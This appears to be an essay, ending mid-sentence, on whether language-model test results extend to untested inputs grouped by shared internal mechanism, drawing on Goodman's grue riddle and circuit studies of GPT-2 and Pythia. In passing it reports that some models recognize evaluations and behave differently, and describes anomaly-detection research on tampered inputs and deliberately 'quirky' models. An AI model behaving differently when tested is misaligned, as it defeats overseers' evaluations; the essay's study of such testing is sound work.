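# Projectibility and the reference class problem for kinds of neural network mechanisms

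## Extending test results to untested inputs by shared mechanism

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers test such models before release, but the tests cover a tiny share of the texts that users will later type. Any general claim about a model's behavior therefore extends results from tested inputs to untested ones. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, suggests a basis for doing this. Researchers could group the inputs that the network processes in the same way, test some of them, and expect the rest to give similar results.

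Whether it is reasonable to expect a test result to hold for untested inputs that share a mechanism with the tested ones is partly an old philosophical question. A class is *projectible* for a property when finding the property in observed members supports expecting it in unobserved ones. Many classes are not projectible. Probability theory has a related difficulty, the *reference class problem*. A single case belongs to many classes, the property occurs at a different rate in each, and it is unclear which rate to use.

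### The inference and why anyone wants it

Written out, the inference is short:

1. Every tested input in class K showed behavior B.
2. The new input x belongs to K.
3. So x will probably show B.

B is some checkable property of the output, such as being correct or being a refusal. K can be any class of inputs, defined by topic, wording or what happens inside the network. If its members belong together because the network processes them by the same mechanism, K is a *mechanism class*. The step from the premises to the conclusion, called *projection*, is not deductive, because both premises can be true while the output for x lacks B. In practice the first premise is usually a rate ("99% of tested inputs showed B"), and the conclusion is then that x will show B with roughly that probability. Either way, the inference also depends on some fact about K and B that neither premise states, because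 a class can fit every observation and still give no ground for prediction, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed with the invented predicate "grue".

The alternative, testing more inputs, can still leave most of them untested, even for a very small task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied *indirect object identification*, in which the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the name of the person who receives the drink. They generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and ran 100,000 of them through GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. If, for illustration, the templates drew on 100 names, 20 places and 20 objects, they would produce about 59 million different prompts, and 100,000 would be about a sixth of one percent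 of them. The templates also cover only a small fraction of the ways English can describe a gift.

Random sampling partly solves the counting problem. If 1,000 randomly drawn prompts all pass, the failure rate among prompts drawn the same way is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But this guarantee holds only for the distribution sampled. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) built shifted inputs for this task and four others by changing details that should not matter, such as taking the names from another language. The model's accuracy fell, even though the correct answer still followed from the same rule. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that no finite set of behavioral tests fully captures how a model will act in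 unforeseen situations.

There are other reasons to distrust test scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that test questions leak into training data, and that some models recognize when they are being evaluated and behave differently. Two models can also agree on every test while one of them relies on a brittle shortcut.

This matters most to people who must vouch for a system. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with aviation and nuclear power, where engineers build to a precise specification and can argue from the design. Developers of a language model have no such specification and find out what the model can do after training it.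 The paper lists mechanistic evidence among seven families of evidence that an AI safety case might use, but warns that arguments from component-level understanding do not fully apply to networks whose internal workings remain opaque.

### How a transformer passes information

GPT-2 small, like most current language models, is a *transformer*. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token position a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors pass through 12 layers, and in each layer two kinds of component add something to them. *Attention heads*, of which each layer has 12, move information between positions. A head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, then uses them to add a transformed mix of information from those positions to the current vector. Researchers say that a head "attends" to the positions with large weights. *Multilayer perceptrons*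 (MLPs) work on one position at a time.

Leaving out some rescaling, the vectors h after layer ℓ are

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))).

The running total is called the *residual stream*. At any depth, it equals the starting vectors plus everything earlier components have added, and later components receive only this total as input. At the last position, the network turns the final vector into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

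Since the contributions add up, a researcher can look for a *circuit* by replacing one component's output, letting the rest of the network run, and observing the logits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that someone proposes is responsible for a given behavior. A *mechanism* is more abstract than a circuit. It is the computation that turns the input into the output, described without the full list of weights (the numbers fixed in training) and activations (the numbers that components put out on a particular input). The description must omit some of this detail because different inputs produce different activations. At the finest level of description, every mechanism class would contain only one input, leaving no other input to project to.

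### The published circuit

A simple algorithm suffices for indirect object identification. It collects the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. Wang and colleagues traced GPT-2 small's computation backwards from the logits and found attention heads that roughly carry out these steps.

At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and write to the residual stream that this name has occurred before, and where. At the final word, "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S for the subject, here John) read this information and write output that steers the later *name mover heads* away from John. Name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to, so they now copy "Mary".

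The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Two of the groups supply the duplicate signal by a second route, and another lowers the correct answer's logit, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to break when they disabled all the name mover heads at once, but the gap between the two names' logits shrank by only 5%, because another group, the backup name movers, took over the copying.

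### Disabling, swapping and measuring faithfulness

Disabling a component is called *ablation*. The crude method, setting the component's output to zero, can disrupt more than intended because later components may depend on the output's usual average level. Wang and colleagues used *mean ablation*, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference prompts kept the same templates but used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. The average therefore preserves the information that a name appears in a certain place but removes the information about which name is the duplicate.

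An *interchange intervention* replaces an activation instead of erasing it. The researcher takes the activation thought to carry some variable from a run on a second input and inserts it into the run on the original input. For example, one hypothesis is that certain heads carry the variable "which of the two opening names is repeated". In the Mary-and-John prompt, its value is "the second". In "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", its value is "the first". If the hypothesis is right, inserting that activation into the Mary-and-John run should steer the name movers away from Mary and make the network answer "John". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such pairs on which the output changes as predicted. Wang and colleagues ran similar experiments and found that the S-inhibition heads carry both the repeated name and its position, with position having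 the larger effect.

*Faithfulness* measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behavior when everything outside it is disabled. For this task the yardstick is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, averaged over prompts. The full model scores 3.56, which for a single prompt would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". With everything outside the circuit at its mean value, the score falls by 0.46 to about 3.10, or odds of about 22 to 1. The circuit's faithfulness is 3.10 / 3.56, or 87%. (Wang and colleagues disabled only attention heads and left the MLPs running, so "everything outside" means every other head.)

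A high average of this kind does not establish that a circuit accounts for every input in the class, so it can mislead anyone who wants to predict a single input. Suppose the full model scores 4 on each of two prompts, while a proposed circuit scores 9 on the first and −1 on the second. Both average 4, so the circuit is 100% faithful by this measure, even though it gives the wrong name on the second prompt.

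A circuit that reproduces a model's outputs on the tested inputs may still not be the model's mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioral faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. In GPT-2 small, a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the published circuit. But when Wang and colleagues removed further heads from both this simpler circuit and the full model, the circuit's score changed much more than the model's. Even the published circuit failed the hardest version of this test, in which a search found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, nearly as large as the original score.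 Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of behavioral variance, and attribute much of the difficulty to redundant pathways. This matters for projection because a pathway that is inactive on the tested inputs may be the one that operates on the untested input x.

The behavior must be defined as carefully as the class. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small prefers the correct name on 99.3% of prompts, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task. The difference is probably due to scoring. A prompt counts toward the higher figure if "Mary" is more probable than "John", whereas a stricter criterion would require "Mary" to be more probable than every other token, and the correct name gets an average probability of only 49%. The prompts may also differ. Either way, "the model does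 this task correctly" is too vague to serve as B.

### Grouping by surface and grouping by mechanism

Testers usually form K by surface features such as topic, language, length, or sentence pattern. They can do this without examining the network's internals, but the network may not respond to the features they chose.

Wang and colleagues reasoned that, since the circuit singles out John by detecting a repeated name, repeating Mary as well should disrupt it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence about the gift, and the model then preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts. In the control prompts, where the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. A tester who sorts prompts by template, length and topic would put both kinds in one class. If the two kinds are equally common in that class, its error rate is 11.9%, which is far from the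 rate for either kind.

Knowing the mechanism gave Wang and colleagues a reason to look at whether "Mary" occurs twice, out of the countless features by which prompts differ. This is a qualified success for mechanisms, because the repetition is itself a surface feature that anyone can sort by once it has been pointed out. Wang and colleagues concede that enough effort would have turned up these prompts without the circuit. They also do not fully understand what happens on them. The S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", a pattern absent from the prompts used to work out the circuit.

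ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an early proposal from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, makes the same distinction in more general terms. In one example, a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In all the training cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. On a new input, the model again predicts a picture of the diamond, and the question is whether it does so for the normal reason or because someone has tampered with the cameras. ARC's method would look for inputs that the model processes unusually, whether or not they look unusual, since even an odd-looking input may get routine processing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) applies the idea to "quirky" models, which researchers train to behave normally on some inputs and anomalously on others.

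The case for expecting mechanism classes to project better rests on the hypothesis that generalization arises from shared computation, which Sharkey and colleagues call a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning. The network's output depends on its input only through the computation in between. If the steps that produced B on the tested inputs also run on x, and nothing else interferes, there is reason to expect x to show B, whereas a shared topic is at best a hint that the steps are shared. The hard part is establishing that nothing else interferes. There is also evidence that a network can handle a single task by several mechanisms, so inputs that share a task may not form a mechanism class.

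Experiments so far have given mixed results. Huang and colleagues identified the variables that a model computes when it solves a task correctly, then checked whether it computed them again on new inputs. On shifted inputs, their best method raised the average AUC-ROC for telling correct outputs from incorrect ones by 13.84% over earlier methods. AUC-ROC is the chance that a method ranks a random correct output above a random incorrect one. This applies the schema, with "computes the same variables" as the test for belonging to K. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that the effect of disabling a component on the original inputs correlated only weakly with its effect on shifted ones. Internal patterns did predict which rule a model would follow on unseen data, even where the model's use of the rule did not depend on them. An internal pattern may thus be a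 good basis for grouping without being the mechanism. Barez and colleagues write that the usefulness of current methods "remains debated", and that the step from understanding a model to making it safer is largely untested.

Even if researchers could identify the mechanism behind every output, they would still have to choose their classes. "Prompts on which the name mover heads copy a name" is a mechanism class, and so is the narrower "prompts on which they copy a name after a single duplicate signal". The schema provides no way to distinguish classes that, paired with particular behaviors, support projection from those that merely fit the tests. An input can also belong to several classes with different error rates, and researchers would have to decide which class should supply the prediction. For example, a new prompt in which both names occur twice belongs to the class of all indirect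 object prompts, the class with an extra sentence and the class with a repeated Mary, where the error rates range from under 1% to over 23%.

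## Goodman's riddle and its form for network mechanisms

The problem of distinguishing classes that support projection from classes that merely fit the tests is older than neural networks. Nelson Goodman gave it its standard form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) and called it the new riddle of induction. In the old riddle, David Hume asked why past observations should be any guide to future ones. Goodman noted that past observations contain indefinitely many regularities and that people extend only a few of them to new cases, and he asked what distinguishes those few from the rest.

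### Grue and bleen

Choose some future time t. A thing is *grue* if either

- someone examines it before t and it is green, or
- nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

An emerald doesn't have to change color to be grue. A stone still in the ground at t is grue if it is blue, and it may always have been blue.

Suppose that it is not yet t and every emerald examined so far has been green. Each of those emeralds is also grue, because it was examined before t and is green. The evidence for "all emeralds are green" is therefore also evidence for "all emeralds are grue". But for any emerald not examined before t, the first generalization implies that it is green and the second that it is blue. If observed instances support a generalization regardless of the words it contains, the evidence supports both predictions equally. Goodman adds that, with a suitable choice of predicate, the same evidence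 would equally support any prediction at all.

Probabilities show where the evidence stops helping. Sober, in *No Model, No Inference*, takes E to be the observation that the emeralds examined so far are green. Both generalizations entail E, so both give it probability 1, and when Bayes's theorem is applied to each, the observations cancel out of the comparison:

P(all green | E) / P(all grue | E) = P(all green) / P(all grue).

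Observing a million more green emeralds before t would not change this ratio. Anyone who now finds "all green" more plausible must have found it more plausible before the observations. Sober attributes this preference to substantive theories about the world, for example that emeralds share a physical structure that determines their color.

Both generalizations become more probable as green stones are found, but a generalization can gain probability entirely from the cases already checked. Sober illustrates this with an urn filled with 1,000 balls from a source that is half red and half green. If the first 250 balls drawn are all green, the probability that all 1,000 are green rises from 2^−1000 to 2^−750, but only because 250 balls have been checked. Each ball not yet drawn is still as likely to be red as green. (Sober puts each ball back after drawing it, which makes green somewhat more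 likely on the next draw, since that draw might repeat an old ball.) Projection needs a process that ties the unchecked cases to the checked ones.

Goodman rejected the obvious reply that "grue" is artificial and complicated because its definition mentions a time and "green" does not. He defined a second predicate, "bleen", which applies to a thing if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green. If we take "grue" and "bleen" as the basic words, then a thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. For a speaker who grew up with these words, "green" is therefore the predicate whose definition mentions a time.

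The two sets of definitions are identical except that green and blue are swapped with grue and bleen, so any test of form (length, number of clauses, mention of times) gives the two speakers opposite verdicts. Norton (2006), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, explains on Goodman's behalf that any notion of "the same" defined from green and blue has a counterpart defined from grue and bleen. It therefore does not help to object that a grue stone from before t and one from after t would not look alike.

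### Things "of the same kind"

Goodman met the difficulty earlier in the book, when discussing dispositions such as flexibility. A rod that bends under pressure is flexible. Most people would also say that some rods nobody has bent are flexible, and the natural justification is that they are "of the same kind" as rods that did bend. But this doesn't settle when two things are of the same kind. An unbent rod shares countless properties with the rods that bent and countless others with the rods that snapped. Goodman warns in a footnote that an appeal to microscopic structure often begs the question, because the rods must be alike in the structural features that matter for bending, and anyone who knows which features those are already knows which rods to project to.

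This passage fits neural networks better than the emerald example does. "The model answers this type of prompt correctly" ascribes a disposition that mostly concerns prompts nobody will ever run, and mechanistic interpretability researchers propose to settle what "this type" means by examining the network's microscopic structure.

Goodman's warning is also unusually concrete for networks. Every prompt runs through the same weights, including the prompts that the model gets wrong, so at that level all prompts are of one kind. At the level of exact activations, each prompt may be its own kind. A researcher has to choose a level of description in between. Sober is more hopeful about microstructure. He argues that if emeralds share a microstructure and it determines their color, there is reason to expect them to be alike in color before examining any. That is true, but the argument depends heavily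 on the condition that microstructure determines color. The corresponding condition for a network is that the chosen description captures whatever determines the behavior.

### Gerrymandering the behavior or the class

The schema for projection has the premise "every tested input in class K showed behavior B" and the conclusion "the new input x, which belongs to K, will probably show B". Goodman's trick can be applied to either K or B.

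The riddle arises first for the behavior in the schema. Let t be the model's release date, let B be "the output is correct", and let B* be "the output is correct if someone tested the input before t, and wrong if nobody did". If the model passes all 1,000 of its tests before release, every tested input shows both B and B*. For an input that first arrives after release, we would predict a correct answer if we used B in the schema, but a wrong answer if we used B*, even though the evidence is the same.

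The other construction leaves the behavior alone and gerrymanders the class. Suppose that a model handles some prompts of a task by circuit 1 and the rest by circuit 2. Testers run 1,000 prompts before release. Circuit 1 handles all of them, and every answer is correct. Consider two classes:

- K1 contains the prompts that circuit 1 handles.
- K* contains the prompts that circuit 1 handles and someone tests before t, together with the prompts that circuit 2 handles and nobody tests before t.

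All 1,000 prompts belong to both classes, so both have a perfect record. After release, circuit 2 handles a new prompt x. Since x is not in K1, the record of K1 yields no forecast. But x is in K*, so the schema yields a forecast of a correct answer, with as much confidence as if the testers had run circuit 2 a thousand times, even though they never ran it.

The forecast can be far off. Suppose that 900,000 untested prompts go through circuit 1 and another 100,000 go through circuit 2, which is right only 40% of the time. K* then has 101,000 members, and the model answers 41,000 of them correctly, or about 41%, even though it was right on all 1,000 tested members. Testing circuit 2 before release would not expose the problem, because a circuit 2 prompt leaves K* as soon as someone tests it, so the model's failures on it never count against the class.

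K* has the same structure as the class of *emeroses*, which Goodman describes in a footnote. An emerose is an emerald examined before t or a rose examined later. All emeroses examined so far have been grue, and "all emeroses are grue" implies that the roses will be blue. Goodman remarks that philosophers had paid little attention to gerrymandered subjects like this one, although these subjects are no easier to handle than gerrymandered predicates.

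No researcher would propose K*, because its definition mentions testing and so is obviously contrived. (Whether a model's answer can depend on an input's having been tested is a separate question.) But the same problem arises with any property that all the tested prompts have and some untested ones lack. If the testers ran only prompts of up to 40 tokens, they could replace "someone tests it before t" with "it has at most 40 tokens". The resulting class contains short prompts processed through circuit 1 and long prompts processed through circuit 2. Like K*, it fits every test result, and its prediction about untested prompts is unsupported. Tests of long prompts would reveal the problem with this version, but the testers haven't run any.

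A gerrymandered class can also have an ordinary name. "Prompts on which the model copies the right name" might cover both circuits without anyone noticing. And a class isn't necessarily gerrymandered because its definition contains an "or". In the GPT-2 small circuit for indirect object identification, backup name movers take over when the name movers fail, so "a name mover or a backup name mover copies the name" is a reasonable description of a single mechanism with a backup component.

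### Projectibility belongs to pairs

Donald Davidson argued that no predicate is good or bad for projection by itself. In "Emeroses by Other Names" (1966), he calls a thing an *emerose*, roughly, if it is an emerald examined before t or a rose not examined before t. A thing is *gred* if it is green and examined before t, or red and not examined before t. Emeralds are green and roses are red, so "all emeroses are gred" seems to be a reasonable generalization, although both of its terms are as contrived as "grue". On this view, projectibility depends on whether the two predicates suit each other, as "gred" suits "emerose" but "grue" does not suit "emerald".

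The example is open to doubt. We have reason to believe that all emeroses are gred only because of what we separately know about emeralds and about roses. The emeroses examined so far are all emeralds, and the fact that they are green gives us no reason to expect roses to be red. If projectible means that the observed members support a claim about the unobserved ones, "emerose" and "gred" are not projectible together, even though the generalization is true.

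Davidson's conclusion holds without the example, because ordinary predicates also support it. A jeweler who has seen fifty emeralds, all green and all bought in Antwerp, has good reason to expect the next emerald to be green but no comparable reason to expect it to come from Antwerp, even though both inferences are about the same class.

Likewise, a mechanism class may support generalizations about one behavior but not another. Suppose a model answers questions about capital cities with one circuit, while components outside the circuit match the model's tone to the user's. Testers run 1,000 politely worded questions through the circuit, and every answer is both correct and polite. Accuracy may well carry over to a rudely worded question that the same circuit handles, since the circuit is what finds the capital. There is no such reason to expect a polite answer. A report that a mechanism class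 is genuine is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for which behavior.

### Many valid explanations of one small network

Philosophers invented the rival classes discussed so far. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a real network has only one reasonable description, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, the function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

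They first listed every subgraph of the network and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Of these subgraphs, or circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each of the 85 by assigning every neuron in it a logic gate (such as AND or OR) whose values matched the neuron's activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

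They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that might carry each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested every candidate placement with interchange interventions and found 159 with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another, in the sense that they involve different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

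All of them give the right output, but the disagreement matters here because different algorithms group the inputs differently. For example, one standard way of computing XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 and then rules out the case where both are. Another standard way checks separately for "only a" and "only b" and outputs 1 if it finds either.

| Inputs a, b | XOR | First algorithm: a OR b | First algorithm: a AND b | Second algorithm: only a | Second algorithm: only b |
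|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Judged by its intermediate values, the first algorithm processes the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the same way, but processes (0, 0) and (1, 1) differently from each other. The second does the reverse. If both algorithms describe a network equally well, the phrase "the inputs that it processes in the same way" does not pick out a single grouping.

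As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest interpretation did not single one out, and Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra node should be enough to dismiss a quite different interpretation.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This gives some reason to hope that networks trained on many tasks are less ambiguous. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

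Language models also have rival circuits, but the differences between them do not always matter for prediction. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models (an openly released family, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) a simple copying task. After a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a mixed control. They extracted circuits three times per condition in each model, for a total of 75. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. Someone comparing the diagrams would have inferred two mechanisms and split the inputs into two classes.

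The split would have been a mistake, because a circuit extracted from one band generally worked on the others as well. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Even repeated extractions from the same band gave different circuits, and Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction procedure samples from a set of interchangeable subgraphs. Their tests can detect a real difference, as they did in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules. The tests did not cover differences at the level of token positions or of features inside a component, so a finer split remains possible.

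Rival descriptions are therefore of two kinds. Some agree on every input anyone might try, and choosing among them is a matter of convenience. Others agree on the tested inputs but differ on untested ones. Only the second kind raises Goodman's problem, and we cannot tell from the tests so far which kind a given pair belongs to.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

A clear case of the second sort comes from the method researchers use to match algorithms to networks. A network may spread one variable, such as "which of the two opening names is repeated", over many neurons. To run an interchange intervention on it, researchers first learn an *alignment map*, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to the variable, replace their values with those from a second prompt, and map the result back into activations. If the output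 changes as it would under the algorithm, they count this as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

Most studies allow only linear maps, though the definition of a match does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that solves the task, given some further conditions. The two most important are that different inputs never produce the same activations at a layer, and that every output can be reached from some activation at each layer. The first condition lets a sufficiently flexible map identify the exact inputs from the activations. The second ensures that some activation yields whatever output the algorithm requires after the swap. The map can then connect the inputs to the required activations like a lookup table, so the match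 depends very little on how the network solves the task.

Such maps have been found in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for the indirect object task whose single intermediate variable is whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible enough non-linear map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A perfect score on this measure is therefore possible even when there is no mechanism to find.

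Another experiment closely resembles Goodman's grue example. The learned maps did well on new prompts as long as the names were familiar, but when Sutter and colleagues fitted a map on one set of names and tested it on a set with no names in common, accuracy was low. Two descriptions had fitted all the earlier evidence equally well: "these coordinates carry the order of the names", and "these coordinates carry the order of the names if the names are on the fitting list, and something else if they are not". The second was nearer the truth. Testing on held-out prompts had not revealed this because those prompts used names from the same list, just as Goodman's emeralds were all examined before t.

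Sutter and colleagues infer that an alignment should generalize beyond its training data before anyone treats it as an insight into the model. Testing on new names is a good check, and it ruled out this particular map. But it can't rule out a map that works for every name anyone has tried and fails on, say, longer prompts. At some point researchers have to restrict the maps in advance, usually to linear ones.

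The restriction to linear maps has some support. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps approached perfect accuracy only as the model itself learned the task. But they admit that they cannot turn this into a formal argument for linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the model itself and so may also have "learned" part of the task. Other researchers have reported that networks encode some information non-linearly. Restricting the maps is much like restricting induction to words such as "green". Goodman's own solution was a restriction of this type. It favored predicates that people have often projected in the past, and it needs a defense, as the restriction to linear maps does.

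### Norton's objection

John Norton, a philosopher of science at Pittsburgh, thinks that the riddle proves much less than its reputation suggests. Philosophers knew before Goodman that a pattern can continue in many ways. Goodman added the claim that *no* account of induction could prefer green to grue, and this claim rests entirely on the symmetry between the pairs green/blue and grue/bleen. Norton then offers a dilemma.

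Suppose first that the symmetry is perfect, so that every fact about green and blue has a matching fact about grue and bleen throughout science. Then there is good reason to regard the two descriptions as the same facts in different notations, like a length in inches and in centimeters. In Norton's illustration, every emerald is carved as a left hand, a right hand or a sphere and sits in a separate space, and no glove can travel between the spaces to compare the hands. "All the emeralds are right-handed" and "those reported before t are right-handed and the rest left-handed" then both mean only that none of the emeralds is a sphere, so an account of induction that chose between them would be choosing only a wording.

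Ordinarily, however, some fact breaks the symmetry. Gems of one type generally have the same color but not the same "grulor", and an account of induction may use that fact to prefer green. The riddle then refutes only the simple rule that instances confirm any generalization, whatever its predicates, because that rule cannot use such facts.

Norton is right about the scope of the riddle, and the first half of the dilemma is useful for networks. The copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted look much like notational variants, at least for predicting copying, and choosing among them requires no theory of induction. K1 and K*, however, lead to different forecasts for the same new prompt.

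The second half is less reassuring, because the schema for projection, as it stands, is the simple rule that Norton gives up. It permits projection for any K and any B with a good record. Repairing it requires facts that favor one class over another, and Norton concedes that such facts rest on further inductions. For example, the evidence that gems of one type share a color comes from gemology and chemistry. Sober reaches a similar position from probability theory, arguing that we can't infer anything about the next case from past ones unless we make assumptions about the process that produces the observations.

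For emeralds, those further inductions were finished long ago, which is why "grue" strikes people as a joke. The corresponding fact for networks would be that a network is generally about equally accurate on inputs handled by the same circuit, or behaves similarly on them in whatever other respect is being tested. Researchers could collect evidence for this from other tasks and other models, as gemologists did from other stones. But they would first have to decide what counts as one circuit, and the XOR network alone has 85 candidates.

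## Accounts that look to the vocabulary: entrenchment, similarity and naturalness

Deciding what counts as one circuit means choosing a description, and several philosophers have held that good inductions differ from bad ones in the descriptions they use. They explain why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not by appealing to the history of the words, the way people perceive, or the structure of the world.

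### Three candidate terms

Three predicates from research on networks are worth trying on these accounts.

"Handled by circuit C" applies to an input if C reproduces the network's behavior on it when everything outside C is disabled.

"Activates learned feature F" comes from *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that researchers train on a model's activations. An autoencoder approximates each activation vector h as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary,

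h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where no coefficient f is negative and training penalizes the use of many non-zero ones. Each direction is a learned feature, and an input activates F if F's coefficient is above zero.

The term "lies in the same linear region" applies exactly to networks whose neurons output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network's output is a linear function of the input plus a constant, and the inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. For example, a network that adds the positive part of a − b to the positive part of b − a computes |a − b|, which is XOR for binary inputs. This network has one region where a is larger and another where b is larger. GPT-2's neurons follow a smooth curve and its attention heads multiply vectors together, so the term is only an approximation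 for language models.

### Goodman's rule of elimination

Goodman gives his own answer to the riddle in the fourth chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He begins with three conditions on a hypothesis of the form "all A are B". It is *supported* if some examined A's are B, *unviolated* if no examined A has failed to be B, and *unexhausted* if some A's remain unexamined. Projecting a hypothesis means adopting it while it meets all three conditions. "All emeralds are grue" meets them as well as "all emeralds are green" does, so he needs a further criterion to choose between them.

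Goodman judges predicates by their record in past inductions. A predicate is well *entrenched* if people have often projected it, or projected other predicates that apply to the same things. People have long projected "green" but not "grue". He holds that the class becomes entrenched, not the word, so a translation of "green" into another language is just as entrenched. A past projection counts toward entrenchment even if the hypothesis later turned out false.

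Two hypotheses conflict if they make incompatible predictions about some unexamined thing. In the later version of the theory, one hypothesis *overrides* a conflicting one if its predicates are better entrenched and it does not conflict with an even better entrenched hypothesis. A hypothesis is projectible if every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. If two hypotheses conflict and neither is overridden, neither is projectible.

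Entrenchment easily rules out projecting the gerrymandered behavior B*, "correct if someone tested the input before release, and wrong otherwise". People have projected correctness for centuries, about pupils, clocks and calculators, but nobody has projected B*.

The gerrymandered class K* is harder to rule out. It combines the tested prompts of circuit 1 with the untested prompts of circuit 2, and no entrenched hypothesis about circuit 2 can override it, because nobody has tested that circuit. But suppose the model has failed every tested prompt of some unrelated task, and let M contain those failures together with the untested prompts of circuit 2. The hypothesis "The model gets all M prompts wrong" is supported, unviolated and unexhausted. M is as poorly entrenched as K*, and the two hypotheses make opposite predictions about circuit 2. Neither overrides the other, so Goodman's rule correctly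 licenses no forecast about the untested circuit.

### New terms and inherited entrenchment

The obvious objection is that a rule favoring old predicates would have kept "electron" out of physics. A term for a newly discovered circuit has no record of past use either.

Goodman replies that a lack of entrenchment matters only when a hypothesis conflicts with a better entrenched one, so a new term can be used to make predictions where no established term competes. He adds that a new predicate can inherit entrenchment. In his example, someone has emptied several bags of marbles from a stack and found that each held marbles of a single color, though the color varied from bag to bag. One marble from a new bag is red. "All the marbles in this bag are red" has a single instance, and nobody has projected "marble in this bag" before. But the hypothesis falls under a more general one, an *overhypothesis*,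 that every bagful in the stack is uniform in color. "Bagful in the stack" applies to the whole class of marbles in the new bag, which makes it what Goodman calls a parent predicate, and "marble in this bag" inherits entrenchment from it. The overhypothesis must itself be projectible, or the same problem of gerrymandered predicates would arise for overhypotheses.

Physicists and chemists have relied on something like this. Hatef (2024), in *Projectibility and Science*, notes that Robert Millikan drew a conclusion about the charge of every electron from measurements of a fairly small number of oil drops, and that Erwin Chargaff based his rules for the composition of all DNA on nine types of organism. Samples of this size are enough if the population is uniform in the relevant respect, just as one piece of copper is enough to show that copper conducts electricity. Hatef objects that appealing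 to uniformity cannot explain where projectible predicates come from, because it presupposes a division into uniform kinds. That seems right as a point about foundations, but asking about bags in general still helps in practice, because there may be evidence about them when there is almost none about a particular bag.

The parent of "handled by circuit C" is "set of inputs that one circuit handles", and the overhypothesis is that a network behaves uniformly within such sets. This overhypothesis has a short record, with mixed results. The copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted carried over to words of other frequencies, but in other experiments the effect of disabling a component on one set of inputs poorly predicted the effect on another.

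Learned features have a longer record of projection, at least as Goodman counts it. Researchers routinely look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, give it a label such as "legal language", and expect the label to fit other inputs. Each time they do this, they project the feature. But a tester needs a record of projections that came true, and entrenchment doesn't measure that.

Linear regions have next to no record, and the reason is arithmetic. A single layer of n neurons that receives d numbers can divide its input space into as many as

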